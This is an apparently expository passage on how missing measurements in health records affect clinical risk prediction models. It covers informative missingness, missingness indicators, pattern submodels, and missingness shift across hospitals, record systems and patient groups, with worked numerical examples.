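Harrell's C barely changed, and Uno's C, which corrects differently for patients with incomplete follow-up, changed a little more. Most of the spread in individual risks came from the added predictors, especially calendar year, and appeared even when averages replaced missing values. But replacing the averages with random draws widened the range of risks for men from 8.6 to 11.2 percentage points. Filling in averages therefore hides differences between patients that could affect whether a doctor offers treatment, even though it hardly changes the overall ranking.

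When missing values are replaced with averages, the published C statistic for QRISK3 is probably only slightly too high, at least by Harrell's measure. It is less clear whether the published calibration also holds, because Pate and colleagues did not compare calibration between the two ways of filling gaps, and much of the degradation that Tsvetanova and colleagues found was in calibration. The direction of any error is hard to predict. Averaging a predictor before calculating the risk can make the risk too low, as in the lactate example. But if doctors mostly measure cholesterol in patients they are worried about, the average of the recorded values is too high for everyone else.

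Tsvetanova and colleagues suggest that if a model will be used both with and without complete data, developers should ideally develop and validate a separate model for each use. An easier first step would be to validate QRISK twice on the same patients, once with multiple imputation that uses the outcome and once with the calculator's own averages. The second validation would give doctors a performance figure for the risks the calculator produces when measurements are missing. If it showed poor calibration, the developers would have reason to build a second model.

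## When the absence of a measurement predicts the outcome

A missing value can be a clue about the patient as well as a loss of information, because clinicians choose what to measure. Filling in the value addresses only the loss. A doctor who orders a lactate test usually has a reason to worry, and a patient who can't name her drugs may be too badly hurt to speak. Missingness is informative when knowing which predictors were recorded improves the prediction of the outcome beyond what the recorded values allow. A model that uses this information can perform better with missing values than it would with complete data.

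### What a test order reveals

The largest study of this effect, *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), used the records of all 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. It examined 272 common laboratory tests. For 233 of them (86%), merely having had the test was associated with three-year survival among patients of the same age, sex and race.

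For 211 tests, patients who were tested were more likely to die than those who were not, and blood gas measurements had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, which include cholesterol and prostate tests from routine check-ups, tested patients were more likely to survive. A missing blood gas result therefore predicts better survival, and a missing cholesterol result predicts slightly worse survival.

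The time of a blood test can indicate how sick a patient is, because doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for people who are well. Among patients whose white blood cell count was normal at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm even when the count was abnormally low (93.0%) or abnormally high (91.4%).

Agniel and colleagues then compared the result of each test with its timing, meaning the hour, the weekday and, for repeated tests, the time since the previous one. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. For 118 of these (68%), the timing predicted survival better than the result did. For lactate, the result was more informative than the timing, but the two together did best.

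These figures show that informative test orders are common, but they are weaker evidence of how much a good model would gain from them. With so many patients, even a weak association is statistically significant. The models were also deliberately crude, with a single test added to age, sex and race. A realistic model would include whether the patient was on a ward or at an outpatient clinic, which explained part, but not all, of the link between the hour of the test and survival.

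### Two risks for the same patient

If gaps are informative, "the patient's risk given the available data" can mean two things. Catoire and colleagues separate them:

P(Y | observed values)

P(Y | observed values, observation pattern)

The missingness-unconditional probability, or values-only risk, ignores whether a predictor is recorded or missing, while the missingness-conditional probability, or pattern-aware risk, takes this into account.

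The numbers used earlier show how far apart the two risks may be in their example of brain injury and anticoagulants. Suppose 200 of 1,000 accident victims take anticoagulants, and 60 of those 200 have a brain injury. Of the 800 who don't take anticoagulants, 80 have a brain injury. As before, 40% of the injured and 90% of the uninjured can say which drugs they take.

| What the record shows | Patients | Injured | Values-only risk | Pattern-aware risk |
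|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes anticoagulants | 150 | 24 | 30% | 16% |
| Does not take them | 680 | 32 | 10% | 5% |
| No answer | 170 | 84 | 14% | 49% |

For a patient who gives no answer, the values-only risk is the average for all accident victims, 14%. The pattern-aware risk is 49%, because half of the patients who can't answer are injured. The two estimates also differ for patients whose record is complete. Someone who says she takes anticoagulants is able to talk, and taking that into account lowers her estimated risk from 30% to 16%.

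The choice between them changes every performance measure. In these 1,000 patients, the values-only risk has an AUC of 0.73 and a Brier score of 0.119, while the pattern-aware risk has an AUC of 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.093. If every patient could answer, the best possible model with the same predictor would have an AUC of only 0.63 and a Brier score of 0.114. The pattern-aware model's pragmatic performance is better than this ideal performance because being unable to answer is a much stronger sign of brain injury than taking anticoagulants.

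A values-only model can also look badly calibrated even when it is perfectly estimated. It predicts about 24 injuries among the 170 patients who don't answer, but 84 occur. This gap arises because the developers chose not to use whether a patient answered as a predictor, so reporting it as an error in the model would be misleading.

### Why the pattern-aware risk is easier to estimate

A researcher can calculate the pattern-aware risks directly from the hospital's file. Of the 150 patients recorded as taking anticoagulants, 24 are injured, so the risk is 24/150. This calculation does not depend on why the other patients gave no answer. The same is true for any predictor missingness mechanism, including MNAR, because the data contain each patient's recorded values, observation pattern and outcome. The method requires known outcomes, enough patients with each pattern and a suitable model, but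 no assumption about the missing values.

The values-only risk for anticoagulant users is 60/200, and it has two parts:

P(Y = 1 | user) = P(Y = 1, R = 1 | user) + P(Y = 1, R = 0 | user) = 24/200 + 36/200

The file contains the 24 injured users who answered. It also contains 84 injured patients who did not answer. Of these, 36 were users, but the file does not show this. To estimate how many of the 84 were users, the researcher has to make an assumption about which drugs they took.

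In this example, a fairly weak assumption is enough. Whether a patient can answer depends only on the injury, so the injured patients who answered are representative of all injured patients. Of those 56 patients, 24 (43%) take anticoagulants. Applying the same percentage to the 84 injured patients who did not answer gives the 36 anticoagulant users missing from the data. Catoire and colleagues prove more generally that, when the outcome is known, multiple imputation can recover the values-only risk if missingness is unrelated to the missing value among patients with the same outcome and the same recorded predictors. This condition is weaker than MAR in their sense.

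It can still fail, because anticoagulants make bleeding worse and injured users may therefore be less able to speak than injured non-users. More than 43% of the injured patients who cannot speak would then be users. The estimate of 30% would be too low, and no check of the data could reveal the error. The pattern-aware risks would still be correct for this hospital.

This explains why methods that give biased coefficients when data are MNAR can nevertheless predict as well as possible: they estimate the pattern-aware risk.

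### Indicators and pattern submodels

The simplest way to estimate a pattern-aware risk is to add a missingness indicator, an extra input that is 1 if the predictor is missing and 0 if it is recorded. The missing value itself gets a placeholder, such as 0. Fitted to the 1,000 accident victims, the logistic model is

logit(p) = −3.01 + 1.35 × anticoagulants + 2.98 × no answer

which returns the 5%, 16% and 49% in the table.

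In a model with several predictors, a missingness indicator raises or lowers the log odds by a fixed amount but leaves the weights of the other predictors unchanged. Those weights often need to change too. In the simulation by Tsvetanova and colleagues, the weight on X₂, which was correlated with X₁, had to rise from 0.5 to about 0.875 when X₁ was missing. To allow for this, developers can let the indicator interact with X₂ or fill in X₁ by regression instead of with a constant.

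Pattern submodels avoid the problem because every weight can differ between observation patterns. In version (b) of the lactate example, where the laboratory's software withholds half of the low results, 35 of the 350 patients without a result die, and a submodel for these patients correctly gives them a risk of 10%. Sensitivity and specificity are then 0.63 and 0.78, the same as with complete data, because "no result" always means low lactate in this hospital. The hospital that filled the same gaps with an average risk of 24% had a specificity of 0.39.

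The drawback is that each pattern needs its own model, and ten predictors with gaps can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, many with few patients or none. One remedy is to fit each submodel to everyone who has at least the predictors it needs. This increases the sample, but some submodels may then estimate the values-only risk and others the pattern-aware risk. In the brain injury example, the submodel for patients who did not answer would use all 1,000 patients and give 14%, the values-only risk, while the submodel for patients who answered would give the pattern-aware 5% and 16%. Catoire and colleagues show that with several incomplete predictors, such submodels may estimate neither risk correctly.

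### Models that accept gaps directly

Many machine-learning models use the pattern of missing values without an explicit indicator. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether lactate is above 2. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) describes a common way to handle gaps in trees, in which the training algorithm sends patients without a value down whichever branch most improves the predictions. If untested patients tend to survive, they join the low-risk branch. The paper also introduces a neural network, based on an earlier design called NeuMiss, that learns to fill gaps and predict the outcome at the same time. The network multiplies its internal values by a record of which predictors are missing.

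A language model that reads a patient's notes as text also has access to the pattern of missing results, since the notes contain no result for a test nobody ordered. The input has no separate missingness indicator to remove, so an evaluator would have to edit the notes to measure how much the model relies on the pattern.

A flexible enough prediction model can still use the missingness pattern after a crude imputation. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that, for any missingness mechanism and almost every smooth rule for filling gaps, the best function of the filled-in data achieves the pattern-aware risk, the lowest error possible when the model knows which values are missing. A learning method that can approximate any function will therefore reach this risk as the data grow without limit, even if it fills every gap with a constant.

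The proof is geometric. With three continuous predictors, complete records spread through a three-dimensional space. If one predictor is filled in from the other two, the records lie on a two-dimensional surface, and if two are filled in from the third, they lie on a curve. For almost any filling rule, the surfaces and curves for different missingness patterns meet only in negligibly small sets. A flexible model can therefore use a patient's position to separate observed values from filled-in ones, and behave like a collection of pattern submodels.

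The same thing happens on a smaller scale with anticoagulants. Recorded answers are 0 or 1, with an average of 0.18. If software replaces missing answers with 0.18, a decision tree can separate that value from 0 and 1 and assign those patients a risk of 49%. Logistic regression cannot do this, because its predicted risk for 0.18 must lie between the risks for 0 and 1.

The theorem assumes continuous predictors, a restriction that matters in medicine. If the software fills gaps in a yes/no predictor such as anticoagulant use with 0, meaning "no", the 170 patients with no recorded answer become indistinguishable from the 680 who said no. The best any model can then do is give all 850 the same risk of 14%. For categorical predictors, *Imputation for prediction* (2024) notes that treating "missing" as its own category is often the most effective approach.

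The guarantee for unlimited data is also less useful in practice, because the best function of the filled-in data may have jumps and can take an enormous number of patients to learn. In their own experiments, Le Morvan and colleagues trained models on 100,000 records with 50 predictors and half of all values deleted. When the chance of a gap depended on the missing value, adding missingness indicators still markedly improved neural networks trained on data filled in with the mean or by chained equations. This implies that 100,000 records were not enough for the networks to recognise filled-in values unaided, and few clinical data sets are that large.

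The joint neural network did best among the methods that could be used in practice. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did poorly. This may be because trees approximate smooth curves in steps, and the outcomes in two of the three simulated problems varied smoothly with the predictors. The ranking may not hold for patient records, where thresholds and yes-or-no predictors are common.

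### Catoire's simulation and the Bordeaux trauma patients

Catoire and colleagues tested their theory on simulated data with a continuous outcome and two continuous predictors, one of which was partly missing. They tried five missingness mechanisms and raised the share of missing values from 0 to 70% in small steps, each time using 1,000 patients for training and 1,000 for testing.

When values were missing purely at random or missingness depended only on the recorded predictor, the pattern-aware and values-only risks were the same, and every method came close to the lowest possible error. Under the other three mechanisms, the pattern-aware risk gave a lower error, and pattern submodels and multiple imputation with indicators came close to that error each time. Multiple imputation without indicators came close to the best values-only prediction when missingness was related to the outcome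 but not otherwise to the missing value. When missingness was related to the missing value itself, this method matched neither risk.

This confirms the theory under favourable conditions. With one incomplete predictor there are only two missingness patterns, so the submodels usually had enough patients. The missingness mechanism was also the same in training and testing.

The researchers then analysed data on 678 adults admitted to a trauma centre in Bordeaux after high-speed accidents. The outcome was severe injury, and 147 patients (21.7%) had one. The predictors were age, altered mental status, a coagulation disorder and hypoxaemia (too little oxygen in the blood), and all but age had missing values. The researchers' published counts show that the missingness was informative, most clearly for hypoxaemia.

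| Hypoxaemia | Patients | Severely injured |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 9 (18%) |
| Absent | 507 | 90 (18%) |
| Not recorded | 121 | 48 (40%) |

Among patients with a recorded oxygen measurement, the share with severe injuries was the same with or without hypoxaemia. Among patients with no recorded measurement, it was more than twice as high. Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may skip the measurement in patients who look stable, which would make a missing value a sign of less severe injury. Their data showed the opposite, which illustrates how hard it is to guess the direction of the effect without checking.

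They compared three methods by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each patient's outcome from a model fitted to all the other patients. The table adds two simple rules for comparison, calculated from the published counts in the same way.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Pattern submodels | 0.165 |
| Multiple imputation | 0.228 |
| Multiple imputation with indicators | 0.299 |
| Average risk (21.7%) for everyone | 0.170 |
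| 40% if hypoxaemia is not recorded, 18% otherwise | 0.164 |

Catoire and colleagues take the pattern submodels' low score as a sign that the observation pattern is predictive. But the submodels barely improve on giving everyone the average risk, which scores 0.170. The 95% confidence interval for the submodels' score, 0.147 to 0.183, includes that value. The submodels also do no better than a rule based only on whether staff recorded hypoxaemia, although that rule has an advantage because it was chosen after seeing the data.

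The scores of the other two methods are too poor for a fair comparison. Their Brier scores of 0.228 and 0.299 are about what would result from giving every patient a risk of 46% and 58%, respectively, when 21.7% were severely injured. Among the 424 patients with complete records, who needed no imputation at prediction, multiple imputation still scored 0.229, compared with 0.129 for the submodels. Catoire and colleagues attribute the failure of the indicators to missing interaction terms. That seems unlikely to explain errors of this size, because a logistic model with useless predictors can still predict the average risk for everyone. A problem in how the predictions were produced seems more likely.

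The trauma data are good evidence that missing measurements can predict an outcome, but weak evidence that pattern submodels perform better than imputation. Splitting the data by pattern can also worsen performance on rare patterns. For the 15 patients who lacked both hypoxaemia and coagulation status, the submodels scored 0.343, worse than the 0.236 for multiple imputation.

### When indicators help and when they harm

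*Imputation and Missing Indicators for handling missing data* (Sisk, Sperrin and colleagues, 2022) compared models with and without missing indicators in simulated data and in critical care records. The comparisons varied the missingness mechanism, the imputation method, whether the imputation used the outcome, and whether values would be missing at deployment. Indicators improved performance in many cases but could do harm when missingness depended on the outcome.

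The brain injury example suggests two ways this can happen. One is that the model will be used only with complete data, say because the hospital obtains every patient's prescriptions from a pharmacy database. The correct risks are 30% for users and 10% for non-users, but the model with an indicator still gives 16% and 5%, because those estimates come from patients who were well enough to answer. It predicts 70 injuries among 1,000 patients, and 140 occur. Multiple imputation that included the outcome but no indicator would have given the right risks.

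The other arises when gaps remain at deployment and the developers combine an indicator with imputation that uses the outcome. In the development data, that imputation correctly puts the number of anticoagulant users among the 170 silent patients at 50, of whom 36 are injured. The fitted model predicts a risk of 72% for silent users and 40% for silent non-users. At the bedside the outcome is unknown, so the software imputes anticoagulant use for silent patients at the 18% rate seen among those who answered, when the true rate is 29%. As a result, the average predicted risk is 46% instead of 49%. The error is small here, but it comes entirely from using the outcome at one stage and not the other. This is consistent with another finding from Sisk and colleagues, that it is better to leave the outcome out of the imputation at development if values will be missing when the model is used.

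Their study kept the missingness mechanism the same at every stage, so it did not measure what happens when recording practice changes. They advise researchers to judge methods study by study.

*Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* (Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) summarises recent work on data from a single point in time as showing minimal benefit from missingness indicators. This is compatible with findings of a larger benefit, because an indicator can help only if the pattern of missing values adds predictive information to the recorded predictors. In a research cohort where nurses measure everyone, the pattern may add nothing.

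Developers of clinical models seldom use missingness indicators. A systematic review covered 16 models for bloodstream infections caused by central lines (catheters in large veins), and only one used them. For 11 of the others, the developers did not report how they had handled missing values, and none of the 16 models' developers discussed what to do when a new patient has a missing value.

Some developers choose a method for each predictor separately. The *Protocol for development and validation of postpartum cardiovascular disease (CVD) risk prediction* plans to use indicators for tests such as blood pressure and cholesterol, because a perceived need for the test may be informative about the patient's health. If there is no entry for a condition such as diabetes, the researchers will assume the patient doesn't have it. They reserve multiple imputation for predictors they expect to be complete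 at deployment. This division is sensible, provided their expectations about future recording are right.

### Useful information or the doctor's own suspicion

On one view, accuracy gained from missing measurements is as legitimate as any other, because a prediction should use everything known about the patient. The pattern-aware risk never has a higher expected error than the values-only risk if both are estimated correctly. Agniel and colleagues argue in favor of this view that a blood test ordered at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and examination of the patient, most of which is not recorded in any other form.

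The opposing view is based on the same fact. If the test order reflects what the doctor already suspects, a model that relies on it may give the doctor no information beyond that suspicion.

Suppose that, among the 1,000 emergency patients in the lactate example, doctors order the test for 80% of those who will die and 30% of those who will survive. A model that uses only whether a patient was tested gives tested patients a risk of 38% and untested ones 6%. Its AUC is 0.75, higher than the 0.70 of the model that uses every patient's lactate result. A study could accurately report the AUC of 0.75, and it would hold for new patients as long as doctors kept ordering tests in the same way.

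But 38 of the 190 patients who die never had the test, because nobody thought they were in danger. A warning would be most valuable for these patients, but the model gives each of them a risk of only 6%, in line with their doctors' failure to see the danger.

A model that predicts outcomes from whether a doctor ordered a test adds nothing for the doctor who ordered the test. It is useful to a manager planning intensive care beds, or a night doctor taking over 60 unfamiliar patients, because test orders reflect the judgements of colleagues who have examined those patients. For these users, the AUC of 0.75 is a fair measure of the model's value. If the model will run when patients arrive, before anyone has ordered a test, a study that includes test orders as inputs overstates its accuracy.

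The AUC or Brier score alone can't distinguish these cases, but two comparisons can help. Researchers can fit a model to the observation pattern alone and see how much the measured values add to it. In the Bordeaux data, the rule based only on whether hypoxaemia was on record did as well as submodels that used all four predictors, so there is no sign that the values added anything. In a stricter test, doctors write down their own estimate of each patient's risk before they see the model's, and researchers measure whether the model improves on it.

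Even a model that passes both tests relies on doctors' ordering habits, which can change once the model is introduced. Groenwold calls this "the curse of knowing" in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*. Once doctors learn that ordering a test raises the predicted risk, they may order it differently, and the order then no longer predicts the outcome as it did when the researchers measured it.

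## Differences in recording between hospitals, periods and patient groups

Doctors' ordering habits can change for many reasons besides a new prediction model, such as a cheaper test, a revised guideline or new hospital software. Different values may then be missing from the records, even if the patients are the same as before.

In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) describe a regional healthcare provider they worked with. It had tested 121,329 adults for covid-19, and its records listed only 40.5% of them as vaccinated. According to public health data, the true share in the region was between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had probably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a football stadium, and the provider had no record of it. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded share could suddenly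 double even if patients' health stayed the same.

Zhou and colleagues call this missingness shift, meaning that P(X, Y) stays the same while P(R | X, Y) changes. A random split of one hospital's data can't show how a model will perform under missingness shift, because assigning patients to training or testing by chance keeps the missingness mechanism the same in both parts. Cross-validation has the same limitation. In both cases, a model that relies on the hospital's recording habits is tested on patients whose data were recorded in the same way.

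### Two copies of the same measurement

Zhou and colleagues show how bad the result can be with two predictors that both equal the same quantity, Z. For example, a laboratory and a bedside device might both measure lactate. Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the outcome is Z plus noise, and the software stores every missing value as 0.

At the old hospital, the laboratory value is missing for 90% of patients and the bedside value for 10%. The best linear model there gives the laboratory value a weight of 0.11 and the bedside value a weight of 0.99. At the new hospital, the two missingness rates are swapped, and so are the best weights. If the old model is used there, it puts nearly all its weight on the bedside value, which is now missing for 90% of patients.

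Excluding noise, which no model can predict, the mean squared error at the new hospital is 0.10 for the best linear model, 0.73 for the old model, and 1 for guessing the mean for everyone. If the rates are 99% and 1% instead, the old model's error is 0.97. As the rates approach 100% and 0%, its error approaches that of guessing the mean, because it predicts 0 for almost everyone.

The old model can also do much worse than guessing the mean. Suppose the outcome is 3X₁ + X₂ + noise, and X₂ is −3X₁ plus some independent variation of its own. The X₁ terms cancel, so the outcome has a variance of only 2 if X₁, the noise and X₂'s own variation each have a variance of 1. If the new hospital never records X₁ and stores it as 0, the old model's prediction is just X₂, and its mean squared error is 10, five times the error from guessing the mean.

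More flexible models sometimes stay accurate when moved to a new hospital. In a simulated yes-or-no version of the first example, a linear model trained at the old hospital had an error of 1.259 times the variance of the outcome, compared with 0.178 for one trained at the new hospital. XGBoost, a form of gradient-boosted trees, scored 0.166 whichever hospital it was trained at, because it could learn that a "yes" from either source is enough. These figures imply much less noise than the paper describes, since with that much noise no model could score below 0.8. In a second problem, where the predictors were not interchangeable, XGBoost scored 0.475 when trained at the old hospital and 0.200 when trained at the new one.

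### When the risks carry over

The rule "use whichever measurement is present" works equally well at both hospitals, but it requires knowing which one is missing. Zhou and colleagues prove more generally that the shift reduces to covariate shift when missing values are marked in the data and missingness is MCAR or depends only on predictors that are always recorded. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the risk for any given input does not.

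The proof is short. Let x_o be a patient's recorded values, r the observation pattern, and x_c the predictors that are always recorded. Then

P(Y, x_o, r) = P(r | x_c) × P(Y, x_o)

Dividing by the same expression summed over Y gives the risk, and the factor P(r | x_c) cancels:

P(Y | x_o, r) = P(Y | x_o)

The right-hand side does not depend on recording, so the risk is the same at every hospital with the same P(X, Y). This also explains why the pattern-aware and values-only risks were equal under these mechanisms in the simulation by Catoire and colleagues.

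*Robust prediction under missingness shifts* (Rockenschaub, Xian and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to all cases in which missingness at both the old and the new hospital depends only on observed values.

Even then, the model's accuracy may differ from the published figure. In an earlier example, the Brier score was 0.136 when the laboratory lost 40% of lactate samples at random. If it lost only 10%, the score would be 0.124. Under covariate shift, researchers can calculate the new score by reweighting the old results, without collecting new outcomes.

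The guarantee is also limited to the best possible predictions, which a real model may not reach. Rockenschaub and colleagues trained models on 100,000 simulated patients with 50 predictors and half the values missing, then tested them with a quarter missing. When missingness depended only on observed data, this change did not affect the best possible predictor, but the trained models lost accuracy. One likely reason is that a model has few examples to learn from when an observation pattern is rare in training.

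### When the software stores a gap as "no"

The vaccination records do not meet the condition that gaps are visible, because a vaccinated patient with no entry looks the same as an unvaccinated patient. If the regional figures apply to the adults in the records, between 59% and 84% of those who appeared unvaccinated had received the vaccine.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 patients are vaccinated, and that 2% of them and 10% of the other 200 develop severe disease. The old system records a random half of the vaccinations, and a new intake form records them all.

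| Entry in the record | Patients, old system | Severe cases | Risk | Patients, new form | Severe cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 400 | 8 | 2% | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| Not vaccinated | 600 | 28 | 4.7% | 200 | 20 | 10% |

A model developed under the old system predicts a 4.7% risk for patients recorded as unvaccinated. After the form changes, their actual risk is 10%, and the model predicts 25 severe cases in total when 36 occur. Its AUC nevertheless rises from 0.59 to 0.68, because the entries now correctly separate vaccinated from unvaccinated patients. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

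This would not have happened if the old system had recorded vaccination status for a random half of the patients and stored "unknown" for the rest. There would have been 400 vaccinated patients with a risk of 2%, 100 unvaccinated patients with a risk of 10%, and 500 unknowns with a risk of 3.6%. The risks for the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups would still be right after the new form arrived.

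Researchers can't work out the missingness rate from such a file alone. If 25% of patients have a recorded "yes", the true share may be 25% with nothing lost, or 50% with half lost. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare two settings. If true uptake is the same in both, the ratio of the recorded shares (here 80% to 40%) shows that the new form captures twice as many vaccinations as the old system. They derive a formula that uses such ratios to correct a linear model without outcomes from the new setting. In the simulation with two copies of a measurement, the correction reduced the error from 1.259 to 0.186.

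The correction did not work on real data. Zhou and colleagues predicted death in intensive care at two hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients. When they moved a model from the second hospital to the first, the correction lowered its AUC from 0.593 to 0.540, while a model trained at the first hospital reached 0.713. In the other direction, the correction lowered the AUC from 0.576 to 0.556. They point out that the hospitals probably differed in their patients as well as their recording, and that doctors choose tests according to the patient's condition. The method treats every difference in recorded shares as a difference in recording, so it corrects wrongly when a condition is actually more common in one group than the other. It suits a sudden clerical change within one hospital much better than a move between hospitals.

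### When missingness depends on the outcome

Visible gaps are not enough if the outcome affects who has them. In the brain injury example, the risk for a patient who can't say whether she takes anticoagulants is, by Bayes' rule,

P(injured | no answer) = P(no answer | injured) × P(injured) / P(no answer) = 0.6 × 0.14 / 0.17 = 49%

The first factor describes how the hospital records data, and it doesn't cancel. Suppose staff start phoning the relatives of patients who can't speak, so more injured patients have an answer on file. The table compares two models from before the change. The pattern-aware model gives risks of 16%, 5% and 49%, and the values-only model gives risks of 30%, 10% and 14%.

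| Injured patients with an answer | True risk, users | True risk, non-users | True risk, no answer | Brier score, pattern-aware model | Brier score, values-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (before) | 16% | 5% | 49% | 0.093 | 0.119 |
| 70% | 25% | 8% | 33% | 0.117 | 0.117 |
| 90% | 30% | 10% | 14% | 0.133 | 0.115 |

The pattern-aware model starts well ahead but loses its advantage at 70%. At 90%, it does worse than predicting the average risk of 14% for everyone, which scores 0.120. No random split of the original data would have produced a score near 0.133.

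Reweighting can't correct this, because the risks have changed. The hospital also can't work out the new risks from the amount of missing data. In the last row, the share of patients without an answer fell from 17% to 10%, and the risk for those patients fell to 14%. If the share had fallen by the same amount because more uninjured patients answered, the risk would have risen to 84%. The hospital needs some new outcome data to tell which change has happened.

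Rockenschaub and colleagues note an exception when a model is moved to a setting with complete data. If the model was developed using multiple imputation that included the outcome, it can still give the right risks, as in the earlier pharmacy database example.

### Missingness indicators when practice may change

van Smeden, Groenwold and Moons (2020), in *A cautionary note on the use of the missing indicator method*, urge caution about missingness indicators in prediction research. The main objection, which Groenwold also raises elsewhere, is the one in the table above.

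The simulation by Rockenschaub and colleagues supports the objection. Regression imputation with indicators was generally a little less robust to a shift than multiple imputation without them. It did particularly badly when missingness depended on the missing value itself and the predictors were only weakly correlated. Ignoring the missingness pattern helped most when the pattern had been highly informative, which is also when indicators look most useful in a random split.

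By contrast, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, argue that leaving out the observation pattern lowers accuracy and doesn't make a model easier to transfer to new settings. Observed values depend on decisions about whom to test, so those decisions still affect a model that leaves out the observation pattern.

They tested this on 31,692 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital, using 21 laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival. Staff ordered fewer tests at weekends for patients who went on to do well. The researchers trained models on weekday admissions, applied them to weekend admissions, and compared them with models trained on weekend patients. For a neural network that ignored the pattern, the overall C-index (a measure similar to Harrell's C) differed by 0.016 between the weekday-trained and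 weekend-trained versions. The difference was 0.011 when the network's inputs included indicators and the time since the last test, and it was the same for a network that also learned to predict which tests staff would order next, and when.

These differences are too small to be conclusive, since each has a standard deviation of about 0.01. In simpler models, adding the number of tests slightly increased the difference, from 0.015 to 0.017. The change from weekdays to weekends within one hospital is also mild. The study provides no evidence that ignoring the pattern makes a model more portable, but it does not demonstrate that using the pattern does.

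Pike (2026) reports a much larger test in *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*. The models predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours in intensive care. One version uses the latest measurements and their trends, and the other adds observation patterns, meaning how often and when staff took each measurement. Pike compares them by log loss, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, so a negative change in the table means that adding observation patterns improved the predictions.

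| Training patients | Test patients | Change in log loss from adding patterns |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital (7,762) | Same hospital, later years (21,682) | −0.0056 |
| One hospital (7,762) | 204 other hospitals (43,878) | +0.0011 |
| Many hospitals | Other hospitals in the same database | −0.0040 |
| Many hospitals | The single hospital, earlier years | −0.0054 |
| Many hospitals | The single hospital, later years | −0.0038 |

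A test on later data from the same hospital would have favoured observation patterns. In the other hospitals, they gave no clear benefit (95% confidence interval −0.0009 to +0.0036, where positive values mean worse predictions). When Pike gave each hospital equal weight, they made predictions worse by a small but statistically clear amount (+0.0034). They improved predictions in only 48% of the hospitals. The trends in the measurements themselves carried over to other hospitals much better.

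The last three rows suggest that a model can learn information from observation patterns that carries over to other hospitals if its training data cover many hospitals' recording habits. The benefit remained when Pike cut the training set to 7,762 patients, so sample size does not explain it. But the single hospital also differed from the others in its patients and definitions, and Pike can't separate the effects of those differences from the effect of varied recording habits.

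At the single hospital, including observation patterns in the model raised the AUC only slightly, from 0.870 to 0.876. The patterns mattered more when recording broke down. After Pike deleted the last 12 hours of measurements, as an interface failure might, the model with patterns had a log loss 0.018 higher than the model without them. Recalibrating both models on records with the same gap reduced the difference to 0.008.

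Missingness indicators are a reasonable choice for a single hospital with stable recording practices. A developer who wants to distribute a model widely needs data from many hospitals to justify using the indicators, and a version of the model without them for comparison.

### A change of record system

The Boston hospital replaced its intensive care record system in 2008, and the new system gave every measurement a new code. The code for heart rate, for instance, changed from 211 to 220045. All measurements therefore went missing at once for a model trained on the old codes, although nurses were still taking them.

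Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, measured the effect in 21,877 patients treated between 2001 and 2012. The hospital shifts the dates in this database to protect privacy, so most researchers can't see the true dates and split the patients at random. Nestor and colleagues obtained the true dates and tested models on each year's patients after training them on all earlier years.

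With the raw codes, the AUC of a random forest (another method that combines decision trees) for predicting death in intensive care fell by as much as 0.29 from its level in the first test year. The AUC fell by 0.13 for logistic regression and by 0.18 and 0.22 for two neural networks. Yearly retraining did not prevent these drops, because in the first year after the switch the training data contained almost nothing under the new codes. The inputs included indicators for missing values, but these couldn't help because the new observation patterns had never occurred in training.

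The researchers then had experts group the 181 codes into 68 clinical concepts, so that both codes for heart rate became the same input. The random forest's largest loss fell from 0.29 to 0.06, and logistic regression's fell from 0.13 to 0.01. This is good evidence that the coding, rather than a change in the patients, caused most of the loss.

With raw codes as inputs, testing on a random split overestimated how well the random forest would perform in future years. Its AUC was 0.82 on the random split but averaged 0.76 over future years, with wide variation from year to year. With grouped inputs, the AUC was 0.86 on the random split and averaged 0.85 over future years.

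Smaller changes also occur without new software. In 2004, staff at the same hospital suddenly began recording one blood pressure measurement much more often.

Nestor and colleagues, Pike, and Jeanselme and colleagues all tested their models retrospectively, using data from the same Boston hospital. None of them followed a model that doctors were using when the recording changed. The studies show how far accuracy can fall, but not how often it falls in practice or how quickly staff would notice. A hospital could run a model silently alongside normal care to find out whether its accuracy falls, before anyone relies on it.

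### Patient groups with different gaps

Recording can also differ between groups of patients in the same hospital at the same time. People who can't afford a test, live far from a clinic or don't speak the doctor's language may have fewer results on file than equally sick people with better access to care. An overall performance figure then averages over two groups with different missingness mechanisms.

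Suppose 800 of the 1,000 emergency patients in the lactate example have good access to care and 200 have poor access. Lactate levels and death rates are the same in both groups. Lactate is missing at random for 10% of the patients with good access and 60% of those with poor access. The software again fills in the average, so the model does not flag any patient who lacks a lactate result.

| Group | Deaths | Deaths flagged | Sensitivity |
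|---|---|---|---|
| Good access | 152 | 86 | 0.57 |
| Poor access | 38 | 10 | 0.25 |
| Everyone | 190 | 96 | 0.51 |

The overall sensitivity of 0.51 is close to that of the larger group and twice that of the smaller one. Reporting results by group would reveal this difference only if the study handled missing values as the hospital does. A complete-case analysis would give a sensitivity of 0.63 for both groups, as would multiple imputation that includes the outcome. Both methods would correctly show that the model is equally good for the two groups when lactate is known, but neither would show that the proportion of deaths it finds in one group is less than half that in the other.

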